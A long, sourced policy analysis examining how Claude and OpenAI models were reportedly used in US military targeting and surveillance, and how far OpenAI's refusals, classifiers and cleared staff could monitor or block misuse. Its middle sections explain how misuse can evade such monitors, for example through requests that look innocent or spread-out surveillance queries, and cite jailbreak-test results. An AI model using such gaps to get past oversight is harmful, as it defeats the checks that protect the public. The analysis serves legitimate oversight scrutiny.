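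It is well established that Claude played some part in the campaign. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The *Washington Post* spoke to three people familiar with Maven, and two said that most parts of the military used the combination of Maven and Claude daily, according to a partial reprint in The News, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke on the record about replacing the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations.

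Claude's role is less clear, because the details come from unnamed people and the reports often attribute tasks to "Maven" without distinguishing Claude from the rest of the software. The table matches the reports to the steps of the kill chain.

| Step | What Maven does | What is reported about Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify a target | Computer-vision models mark objects in drone and satellite images (CSIS) | "Target identification" (the *Journal*, in Olson) |
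| Rank the targets | Produces lists in order of priority | Part of the system that did the ranking (the *Post*, in The News) |
| Choose how to strike | Ranks available aircraft and weapons by distance, time and fuel | Simulated battle scenarios; no report that it chose weapons |
| Strike | A user gives the order on screen | No report that it ordered or carried out a strike |
| Judge the result | Shows the effects through live feeds | "AI tools" evaluated strikes, with no model named (the *Post*, in TASS's *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*) |

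TASS's summary of the *Post* also reports that Maven had identified "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates, before the war began. TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in the subject, so its summary deserves some caution.

Computer vision, which recognizes vehicles and buildings in images and is a different technology from a chatbot, probably did much of the work of finding targets. In a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, a former chief technology officer for Maven said language models can take in thousands of these detections and look for patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official worked at the agency that ran Maven's computer-vision effort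 and may have been biased in its favor.

The pace of the campaign is at least consistent with large gains. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. After 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of judgment, but its evidence is mainly about speed and staffing and includes no error rate.

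Critics cited the destruction of civilian buildings in Iran as evidence that the military relied too much on AI, made targeting errors and killed civilians unnecessarily. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one. Neither side has published the information needed to settle the dispute, such as how long officers spent on each proposed target and how many they rejected. The rate of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long each review took, because planners had prepared many of the targets in advance and many officers worked at once.

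Scientific American wrote that Claude summarizes information but "can't pull a trigger". The Iran reports are therefore weak evidence for the lawmakers' fear of weapons that act without human control. They are more relevant to a related fear, that a person approves each strike but depends on a machine for nearly everything known about the target. The closest report of real autonomy, noted by The Intercept, appeared in August, when the *New York Times* described the use of fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. It has no known connection to Claude or ChatGPT.

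### The strike on the school

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. The Intercept reports that the strike killed 120 schoolchildren. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know.

CNN concluded that the DIA had an outdated record classifying the school as a military target, and that this was at least partly to blame for the strike, according to an account in *The Guardian* that Poulson cites. This is the best available explanation, and it doesn't require AI, since a wrong database entry could have led to the same strike in 2003.

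However, the finding doesn't rule out that the software contributed. If Maven or Claude relied on the old record and put the school on a long list, the person approving the list may have had little reason to check the school again. A well-designed system might also have caught the error by detecting that recent images showed children in a schoolyard. No public evidence establishes whether Maven proposed this target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or what checks an officer made. The evidence therefore doesn't support claims that AI bombed the school or that it had no part.

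OpenAI's models were almost certainly not involved. The company had reached its agreement only the evening before, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated it, later said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reports that on the day of the deal, the military could use ChatGPT only on unclassified systems.

### OpenAI's models before the deal

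OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the ban. By then the government could also get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them on its own cloud service. In May 2024, Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, for US intelligence agencies on a top-secret cloud that is cut off from the internet. Later that year, The Intercept reported that Africa Command, which runs US military operations on most of that continent, had bought OpenAI technology through Microsoft. The Intercept called this the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI technology for war-fighting forces.

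An OpenAI model was on a classified network almost two years before the February deal, although OpenAI had not put it there. Nobody has reported what analysts did with it. OpenAI has said that Pentagon intelligence agencies will not use its services, but that assurance concerns its own agreement and may not apply to what Microsoft sells them.

OpenAI's direct work for the military began with less contentious projects. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, a post from 9 February 2026, OpenAI mentioned helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools for cyber defenders and announced that ChatGPT would join the GenAI.mil portal. The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August. The Department of War says it is for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration.

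MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil since it opened in December 2025. ChatGPT was not available there for most of that period, so the total is a poor guide to OpenAI's share of use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official with access to the portal was unimpressed by it and could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems.

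ChatGPT Mil is an unlikely tool for targeting, since information about targets is usually classified. That reasoning doesn't rule out surveillance, because data from brokers isn't classified and the portal can handle "controlled unclassified information", a category that includes personal records. No report shows anyone using ChatGPT Mil for surveillance.

OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command is more suggestive, but the evidence is just as weak. Poulson noted that the command was among the first to act against Iran, attacking its communications networks before the strikes. But the contract is for training, which most likely means teaching staff to use the software, and nothing links OpenAI's models to the attacks.

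### OpenAI's models on classified networks

Evidence of classified use under the new agreement began to appear in the summer. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, and that all Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and had found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

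Michael's remarks are the best public evidence that OpenAI's models now run inside the military's main targeting software. They come from a named official with direct responsibility, but he had a reason to make the switch sound easy, since he had led the Pentagon's side of the quarrel with Anthropic. People who have "seen" ChatGPT on Maven may have been testing it, and his remarks don't show how the work is divided among OpenAI, xAI and any other supplier.

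Later reports agree with him about Claude and add a little about its replacements. In early October, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and that the intelligence analysis on Maven had moved to other models (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). A Korean summary of the BBC's reporting adds that the military's use of OpenAI's tools had reportedly grown (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar had a commercial interest in saying that the change had not made it worse.

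If ChatGPT has replaced Claude in Maven, the reports from Iran are the best available guide to what it might be doing: reading intelligence, helping to identify and rank targets, and running scenarios. That is an inference from the software, and OpenAI's safeguards or a different division of labor could make it wrong. Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own way, so operators who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes may be slower to spot ChatGPT's.

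The lack of any report that the military has misused OpenAI's models is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Claude's role in Iran became public within days, but it was part of a large war, and officials were already talking to reporters about the feud with Anthropic. A search of purchased data causes no visible damage, so it can stay secret for much longer. The DIA searched Americans' location data for two and a half years before telling anyone outside the government, and it disclosed the searches only because a senator with a security clearance had asked.

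## OpenAI's technical safeguards

If the military misused an OpenAI model on a classified network, OpenAI might be the only outsider able to notice. The company bases its claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines on four protections: cloud-only deployment, models trained to refuse some requests, classifiers, and cleared staff "in the loop". *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan as writing that technical controls "are often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

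Mulligan has a point, since a filter can act before any harm is done. But the terms of the safeguards were unsettled when OpenAI described them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that four days later, on 4 March, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms "are still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms, so at least part of the system OpenAI described had not been fully designed. The result may be in the contract's "System Oversight" section, the only one the government redacted in full.

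### What each layer could catch

In a cloud deployment, the model stays on servers in a data center, and users send it text over a network and get text back. Every request passes through a point where software can inspect, record or block it, though the arrangement catches nothing without that software. Engineers can also replace a faulty model in one place. OpenAI would lose both advantages if the military held its own copies on laptops or drones. On a classified network, however, OpenAI's staff in San Francisco can't simply log in and look at the requests.

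AI companies train models to refuse certain tasks by rewarding them for declining. These refusals work best on blatant requests. For example, a model might refuse an officer who asked for the names and addresses of everyone at a protest. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off" and will not remove key safeguards to improve performance. Those assurances largely leave open how often the military's version will refuse requests. The Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

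Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the main weakness of refusals in a memo to his staff that leaked in early March. He wrote that a model does not "know" whether a human will check its answer or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners. It also cannot determine whether people consented to the use of their data. The model has only the text it receives, which may describe the data wrongly. Amodei estimated that safeguards of this kind are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

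The percentages are a guess, and he made it while attacking the competitor that had just replaced his company. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologized for the memo. But his argument about missing information is sound, and it applies equally to Claude.

A classifier has the same problem if it reads only the text that the model reads. But OpenAI can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, which could help when a new kind of misuse appears. A classifier could also compare many requests and detect that one account had ordered 5,000 profiles of people in the same city, even though each request seemed ordinary. OpenAI said it would run and update classifiers, but it did not say whether they would compare requests over time, or whether they would block an answer or only flag it.

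Who runs the classifier also matters. According to The Decoder, Palantir had offered both AI companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei dismissed the offer as a way to placate unhappy employees. OpenAI would have little basis for claiming independent verification if the filter belonged to a defense contractor.

OpenAI's cleared researchers could hardly approve every military request beforehand, though the phrase "in the loop" implies that they would. OpenAI itself describes a slower job for them, which is to "help improve systems over time". The cleared engineers who work alongside military users may be more useful for catching misuse, because they could learn from a conversation what a project is for. Refusals and classifiers lack that information.

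### Does the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, and this holds for some weapons. A drone that must recognize a moving vehicle while an enemy jams its radio cannot rely on a distant data center, so it needs software on board. Keeping OpenAI's models off such drones rules out using the models for this purpose.

A weapon can act without human control even if the software that chooses its targets is hundreds of miles away. The definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09 doesn't depend on where the computer is. A cruise missile, for example, can fly to coordinates it received before launch. If a model in a data center reads intelligence reports and picks a building, and a second program sends the coordinates to the missile and launches it, no person has chosen the target, even though the missile needs no AI on board.

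The cloud limit therefore rules out one way of building an autonomous weapon but leaves another. In the missile example, the only safeguards are the rule that a person must give the order and possibly OpenAI's filters. Glover relays a similar criticism from an unnamed source, who told The Verge that large algorithms in the cloud already do much of the work in the kill chain, including identifying and tracking targets. The source added that mass surveillance involves so much data that it is practically impossible outside the cloud. OpenAI seems to concede the point about surveillance in its FAQ, which lists cloud-only deployment among the reasons its models cannot power autonomous weapons but not among the reasons they cannot carry out mass surveillance.

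Most military use of a language model is likely to be less dramatic than the missile example. A remote model suggests or ranks targets, and a person decides. The military reportedly used Claude this way in Iran. *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, states that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process need "heightened scrutiny". It also states that appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every action the system takes.

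A remote model can do harm without being connected to a weapon, because people act on what it writes. According to Forlini's *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (2026), CNN reported in September that the US military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate AI-generated intelligence report. Forlini does not connect the error to OpenAI, but cloud-only deployment would not have prevented it, because a cloud model can write such a report.

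### One request on a classified network

The table shows the path of a request from the Army analyst in the earlier example, who asks which phones were at the protest outside city hall. The March contract language probably bars this search. OpenAI has not published the design of its classified system, so the path is a reconstruction based on how such systems generally work.

| Stage | What OpenAI could see | What could get in the way |
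|---|---|---|
| The analyst types a question into a military application | Nothing, unless an OpenAI engineer works beside the analyst | Another company may own the application |
| The application sends the question and the records to the model | A classifier can read everything sent, but no person has seen it yet | The text may contain only phone IDs, times and coordinates, with no mention of a protest |
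| The model answers or refuses | A classifier can read the answer and perhaps block it | The answer is a list of IDs, which looks the same as the result of a permitted search |
| The system records the exchange and any warning | Cleared staff can read the record if they have access to it | Secrecy rules may limit the record to people assigned to that project |
| The analyst uses the list | Nothing | The list may go to another unit or department |

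OpenAI's safeguards have the best chance of working in the middle three stages, where its software handles the text. Its employees are involved only at the fourth stage, and a security clearance does not guarantee them access, because the most sensitive projects have their own lists of people allowed to know about them.

If an OpenAI engineer read the record and thought the search crossed a red line, the engineer could tell a cleared colleague who works on the same system or a cleared manager with a reason to know. The engineer could not tell an uncleared executive, as Senator Warner and his colleagues pointed out in March. The engineer could perhaps say there was a problem without describing it, but an executive would find it hard to cut off a military customer on that basis.

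Outside the company, the engineer could go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to a congressional committee with the right clearances. Federal law protects many contractor employees who report wrongdoing through these channels, but classified details may go only to people authorized to receive them, which excludes reporters. According to Glover, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that the contract's vague wording would let OpenAI's leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon used the model lawfully but without their knowledge.

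By July OpenAI was claiming less visibility into how customers used its models, writing in its principles that it may work in highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". It also wrote that government officials should be able to oversee high-risk deployments, with audit logs and misuse classifiers added "where the risk warrants". The principles cover all of OpenAI's government customers, so they don't prove that the Pentagon's system lacks audit logs or classifiers. But they are hard to reconcile with a promise of independent verification, because OpenAI must rely on the customer to report any use it cannot see.

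### What Anthropic could not see

A supplier may know little about how the military uses its models. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, explaining that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He still thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

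The Next Web rightly found the two statements difficult to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's general practice of having an officer approve each strike. It was reasonable to believe that the Pentagon, his customer, followed this practice, but he had no records to check whether it did.

Anthropic had already made the same point to a federal appeals court in April, adding that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This helped its case, because the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much influence over military systems. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because it needs to persuade its employees and the public that it has kept control.

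If OpenAI can change its safety stack at will, it has a kind of power over military software that the Pentagon treated as a security risk when it suspected Anthropic of wanting it. Mulligan's explanation is that the Pentagon never minded refusals, and that a company could "refuse whatever requests you want" as long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. Her account fits poorly with an unnamed official's complaint to Axios in February that the Pentagon could not have Claude unexpectedly blocking its work. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it would not accept from Anthropic, or it expects OpenAI's filters to block very little.

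### Why false alarms matter

Even a good classifier has trouble with rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military sends a million requests a day and 10 of them cross a red line. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 requests, or about 10,000, so only about one warning in 1,050 is real.

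Reviewing 10,000 warnings at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, a full working day for more than 40 people, all of whom would need clearances and access to the projects concerned. Each reviewer would see about 240 warnings a day and find a real one about every four working days. People tend to stop worrying about warnings when more than 99.9% of them are false, so reviewers would probably miss some of the 9.5 real ones too. If a reviewer also had to find out where the data came from, two minutes would not be nearly enough.

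OpenAI could instead let the classifier block every request it flags. That would need no reviewers, but it would refuse 10,000 legitimate military requests a day, some of them perhaps urgent. The Pentagon would soon ask OpenAI to make the classifier less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real cases.

A second, slower model could improve these odds by rechecking the 10,000 warnings and passing on only the most serious. Real surveillance would also rarely consist of a single request. An agency that wanted profiles of a whole city would send thousands, and a reviewer would need to recognize only one to start asking questions. This is probably the best argument for classifiers on a classified network, but it fails if the requests all look innocent for the same reason, because the classifier would then miss them all.

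### What tests have measured

Published results suggest that the invented rates are plausible. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of Claude with 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get past its safeguards and obtain help with dangerous weapons. With only its trained refusals, Claude failed to block 86% of them. Adding classifiers to its inputs and outputs cut this to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

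The researchers chose prompts meant to succeed, so the 86% does not show that models usually comply with forbidden requests. It does suggest that refusals alone are weak against a determined user and that classifiers add a lot of protection. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would reduce daily false alarms from 10,000 to 500, which two or three people could review.

These results may not carry over to the Pentagon. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can judge them from the text alone. A request for a list of phones near city hall may be for lawful intelligence work or for the surveillance of protesters. If the wording is the same in both cases, no amount of training can teach a classifier to tell them apart. The filter would also have to let through a lot of material about weapons and targets, which filters for the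 public usually flag.

OpenAI's tests for military use are harder to assess. Forlini reports that Sarah Yager, who in June became the company's first human rights and responsible deployment lead, brought in international experts to try "really high stakes" prompts on its models. Engineers then adjusted the models, partly to improve their answers about the laws of war. Yager said this "had never been done before". If so, OpenAI's models had not gone through this process when the company agreed in February to supply them to the Pentagon. Forlini gives no success rates and doesn't specify whether the experts tested the models that the military uses.

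OpenAI's posts about the agreement contain no test results from the classified network either. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing, but that was for ChatGPT on unclassified work. Such testing usually checks whether outsiders can get at the data, so a system can pass it and still help authorized users do things that OpenAI forbids. The Pentagon may have better information. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department can test models before deploying them, and this is presumably true of OpenAI's models too.

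### Who sets the limits at OpenAI

Someone has to decide what a classifier should count as a violation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Caroline Zier with that job in its headline, but the November article gives her title as lead for national security strategic initiatives and doesn't describe her as having the final decision on any use. Zier has worked in defense policy for more than 15 years and was most recently deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

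Several of her colleagues also work on the subject. Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, was OpenAI's head of national security policy in April, when Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reported her views. Mulligan has led national security work in the company's government business, and Yager works on human rights in military uses. In an older post, OpenAI wrote that its Product Policy and National Security teams evaluate each proposed use.

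OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the July principles to the existing Pentagon work. In the principles, OpenAI promises a "set process" for such decisions but doesn't name anyone to run it. The company compares the process to common law, in which each decision guides later ones. It will share those precedents with its staff only as far as "legal and security obligations" allow, so most employees may never see the decisions about classified work.

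People who have worked at the Pentagon know how it operates and which questions to ask, and they are more likely to qualify for the necessary clearances. They may also accept its assurances more readily than an outsider would. Yager has told an audience that she lies awake wondering what the military will do with AI in targeting. She hesitated before taking the job because she suspected that OpenAI might want her for its image, and says she has since changed how its models respond. It is not public whether she or anyone else on the list could stop a military use that the Pentagon wanted.

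## What OpenAI and the Pentagon answered

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no public reply from OpenAI or the Pentagon to the March letters from Wyden, Warren, and Warner and his colleagues. Either could have replied privately, and Warner's group had offered to receive some details by classified courier.

Hegseth had probably not answered Warren's March questions about weapons and surveillance by 6 July. That day, she complained to him about the Pentagon's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" and repeated those questions almost word for word. Her complaint was only about the Pentagon, so it doesn't show whether Altman had replied.

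On 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to run their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warren added a question about whether OpenAI's terms on that date were the same as on 28 February. If anything beyond the March amendment had changed, the eight sentences on OpenAI's website might be out of date.

The public record of the two sides' answers consists of Senate testimony, letters to a human rights group, press statements, posts on X and leaked remarks to staff. Testimony deserves the most weight, because senators can ask follow-up questions and a witness who misleads a committee risks prosecution. A company's letter is at least deliberate. Posts on X are easy to attribute, but OpenAI's people wrote many of theirs in haste that first weekend. The reliability of a leaked remark depends on the leaker's memory and motives,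 though executives are sometimes franker with their own staff than with anyone else.

### Testimony in the Senate

Hegseth appeared before the full Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April. Warren and four of the six senators behind Warner's letter attended, according to the attendance list in the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026). Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked whether he could guarantee a human in the loop on any targeting decision made with AI. Hegseth talked instead about Anthropic's refusal to "accept our terms of service" and called Amodei an "ideological lunatic", according to The Verge's *Pete Hegseth goes out of his way to call Anthropic CEO*. He was more willing to discuss the benefits of AI, telling the committee that its advantage "applies to any number of capabilities", according to Lee's *As US military goes full speed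 ahead on AI* (2026).

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with both companies, testified on 19 May before the Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The hearing was about research budgets, but senators spent much of it discussing Anthropic, according to the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

Senator Kelly asked Michael why troops were still using Claude in the war with Iran after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a law about adversaries who might "sabotage" or "subvert" military systems. Kelly noted that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had told the Senate on 24 March that this use was "active". He asked why the Pentagon would leave Claude with the troops "one second longer" if it was that dangerous.

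Michael answered that the Pentagon had frozen the software. It had stopped accepting updates from Anthropic, and the cloud provider had blocked access so that nobody could change the code during a battle. Kelly replied that the frozen code must then have been safe all along. Michael disagreed. He said Anthropic's restrictions might still be built into the code, and the military was avoiding the uses they might affect.

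Kelly then asked how the Pentagon could apply a law written for foreign spies to an American company. Michael cited Anthropic's terms of service and its "posture", including its questions about whether the military had used Claude inappropriately in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said these suggested that Anthropic was not "a reliable partner". Kelly objected that asking how a product was used doesn't make a company unreliable. Kelly's argument was stronger, because Michael had described a difficult supplier, not a saboteur. In September, however, two judges on a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel accepted an argument about reliability similar to Michael's.

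No senator asked Michael about OpenAI's red lines, its safety stack or the March amendment, although Kelly and Slotkin had both signed the letter to Altman. His statements about Anthropic still bear on OpenAI in two ways. First, the Pentagon was able to keep using Anthropic's model while shutting the company out of it. OpenAI says it will keep control of its safety stack and update its classifiers, but it has published no clause that would prevent the Pentagon from doing the same to it in a dispute. Second, Michael had held it against Anthropic that the company asked questions about a past operation, and OpenAI would have to ask such questions to investigate a suspected breach.

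Michael mentioned OpenAI's terms only briefly. He told Kelly that every other major AI company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its products for "all lawful use cases", and added, "OpenAI agreed to that". When Kelly asked how many had agreed after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, Michael said all of them, although xAI had made its deal earlier.

Kelly suggested that the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what they had to accept. "Absolutely no", Michael answered, and then, "Maybe OpenAI." He described OpenAI as a direct competitor of Anthropic that had "sort of tried to slide in", and contrasted it with "real big companies with proper corporate governance" such as Google and Microsoft. The description was odd, since he had publicly praised OpenAI in February for its good faith as a partner. It also conflicts with OpenAI's account of its motives, which emphasized calming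 the dispute. Michael couldn't know those motives, but he had negotiated with Altman.

The subcommittee's Republican chair, Joni Ernst of Iowa, asked about Directive 3000.09. She said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, and she doubted that the directive could keep up. Michael said the policy "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often in future. He gave defensive examples, such as machines that hunt for mines and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

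Warren had asked Hegseth whether he planned to change this directive, and Michael's testimony nearly confirmed that a change is planned. Michael gave no date or draft, and said that the Pentagon's policy office would take the lead, but all his examples require more autonomy. A looser directive could weaken OpenAI's weapons clause, unless the company is right that its contract locks in the policies as they stood in February 2026.

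### OpenAI's letters to Amnesty International

Since March, OpenAI's most formal public account of its safeguards has been in its letters to Amnesty International. In a letter of 15 April, the company argued that democratic security and human rights are closely connected, and that democratic governments need to understand advanced AI's capabilities and risks. In a second letter on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) listed the three red lines and stated that they "are included in our agreement" with the Pentagon. The conditional clauses on OpenAI's website support only a weaker claim.

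The company also told Amnesty that it "will incorporate technical guardrails" to refuse, limit or redirect forbidden requests, and that embedded staff "will provide oversight". More than ten weeks after the deal, it was still describing these protections in the future tense. That may only be the drafter's habit, or the system may not have been fully running yet, since the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI's models as replacements for Claude in June.

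Warren had asked whether OpenAI would revoke the Pentagon's access if it crossed a red line. OpenAI told Amnesty that if it finds "noncompliant activity", it will "work with the Department to remediate". It didn't mention suspending or ending access, although in February it had claimed a right to terminate. Working together to fix the problem is a sensible first step if someone has made a mistake, but it would achieve little if the Pentagon's leaders had ordered the activity and thought it lawful.

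Much of the rest of the letter describes OpenAI's rules for "commercial users" and its "commercial model behavior standards". Those rules forbid help with mass domestic surveillance and require human review of high-stakes decisions in national security. The senators wanted to know whether the Pentagon's versions of the models follow the same standards, and the letter doesn't make that clear.

### Posts on X and press statements

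Many people on X were confused by the deal. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that the Pentagon had just accepted from OpenAI the two conditions it had refused from Anthropic, and asked, "Can someone explain?" Jeremy Lewin of the State Department gave the first official account of the contract in an X post that TheWrap reproduced, writing that it "flows from the touchstone" of all lawful use.

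Lewin worked for a different department, and he didn't explain how he knew the terms. But OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan described the contract much the same way, and so did Michael under questioning in May. People on both sides therefore agree that the contract starts from permission for any lawful use. They disagree about whether OpenAI added anything beyond what the law already requires.

Altman's remarks suggest that he hadn't asked for much more. On 27 February he wrote to his staff that OpenAI would seek a contract covering any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of these exceptions. Presumably he meant that the first was unlawful and the second unsuited to the cloud. If so, OpenAI was already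 relying on the law and on cloud deployment to rule out these uses, whereas Anthropic wanted separate prohibitions.

Altman drew the same contrast in his question session on X the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had seemed "more focused on specific prohibitions in the contract, rather than citing applicable laws" and "may have wanted more operational control than we did". He also said that the Pentagon had made no threats, explicit or implicit, before OpenAI agreed. That may well be true, but OpenAI agreed hours after the ban on Anthropic, so a threat would hardly have been necessary.

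Relying on the law to prevent a use works only if the law forbids that use. Field objected in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* that the law "doesn't say what Sam Altman claims it does". The clearest case is Mulligan's claim that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyze commercial data on a large scale. The Pentagon's own record of buying such data contradicts this claim. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Pentagon also reportedly asked Anthropic to allow such analysis, and it would have had little reason to ask if it thought it had no authority to do it.

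Senator Wyden told The Intercept that anyone who claims such purchases aren't happening "simply doesn't know what they're talking about". Mulligan's claim is also hard to reconcile with her own remark on X that OpenAI could not protect against agencies buying commercial datasets. She may have meant only what the contract lets the Pentagon do with the models, but she did not write that. She had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, but on 3 March she told another user, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

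In February, before the deal, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell posted that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". The post doesn't commit the department to anything, and "involvement" could mean no more than a commander's decision to switch a weapon on. In May, Michael told Kelly that Google might offer better capability "from an autonomous weapons standpoint", which shows that the department had some interest in the subject.

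In press statements, OpenAI and the Pentagon both denied that any signed contract in force requires "minimal refusal rates". When ABC News asked about reports that the military had used Claude in Iran, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security. Three weeks later, Davies acknowledged in the Senate that the military had done so.

### What Altman told his staff

On 3 March, the day after OpenAI announced the amendment, Altman spoke to a divided audience at another all-hands meeting. Gizmodo reported that, before the deal, 96 employees had signed a letter urging the company to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing.

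Altman told employees that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology. He said an employee might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." ABC News attributed the remarks to a single unnamed source in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, published by The Pulse of NH. According to The Intercept, CNBC separately reported that Altman said Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

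This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim that it can enforce its red lines, because a company can refuse a whole category of work without judging particular missions. Four days earlier, Altman had told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model comply if the model refused a task. Together, his remarks suggest that OpenAI may limit what the model will do but has no say over what the military does with the answers it gets.

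The distinction works well for a clear rule, such as never letting a model launch a nuclear weapon, but badly for surveillance. Whether a search of phone records crosses the red line often depends on why an analyst is running it, so OpenAI would have to judge an operation to apply its own rule. If Hegseth makes the final decision on operations, he probably makes it in most of the disputed cases too.

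When asked on X whether OpenAI could get the same label as Anthropic in a future legal dispute, Altman replied that the company would fight if it had to, but that this "clearly exposes us to some risk", Fox Business reported.

### The Pentagon's case against vendor limits

The Pentagon's practical argument starts from its dependence on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of defense leaders realizing how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access to it could mean. On a March podcast, in a passage Kelly read out at the hearing, Michael asked what would happen if "some guardrail kicked up, some refusal happened" during a fight.

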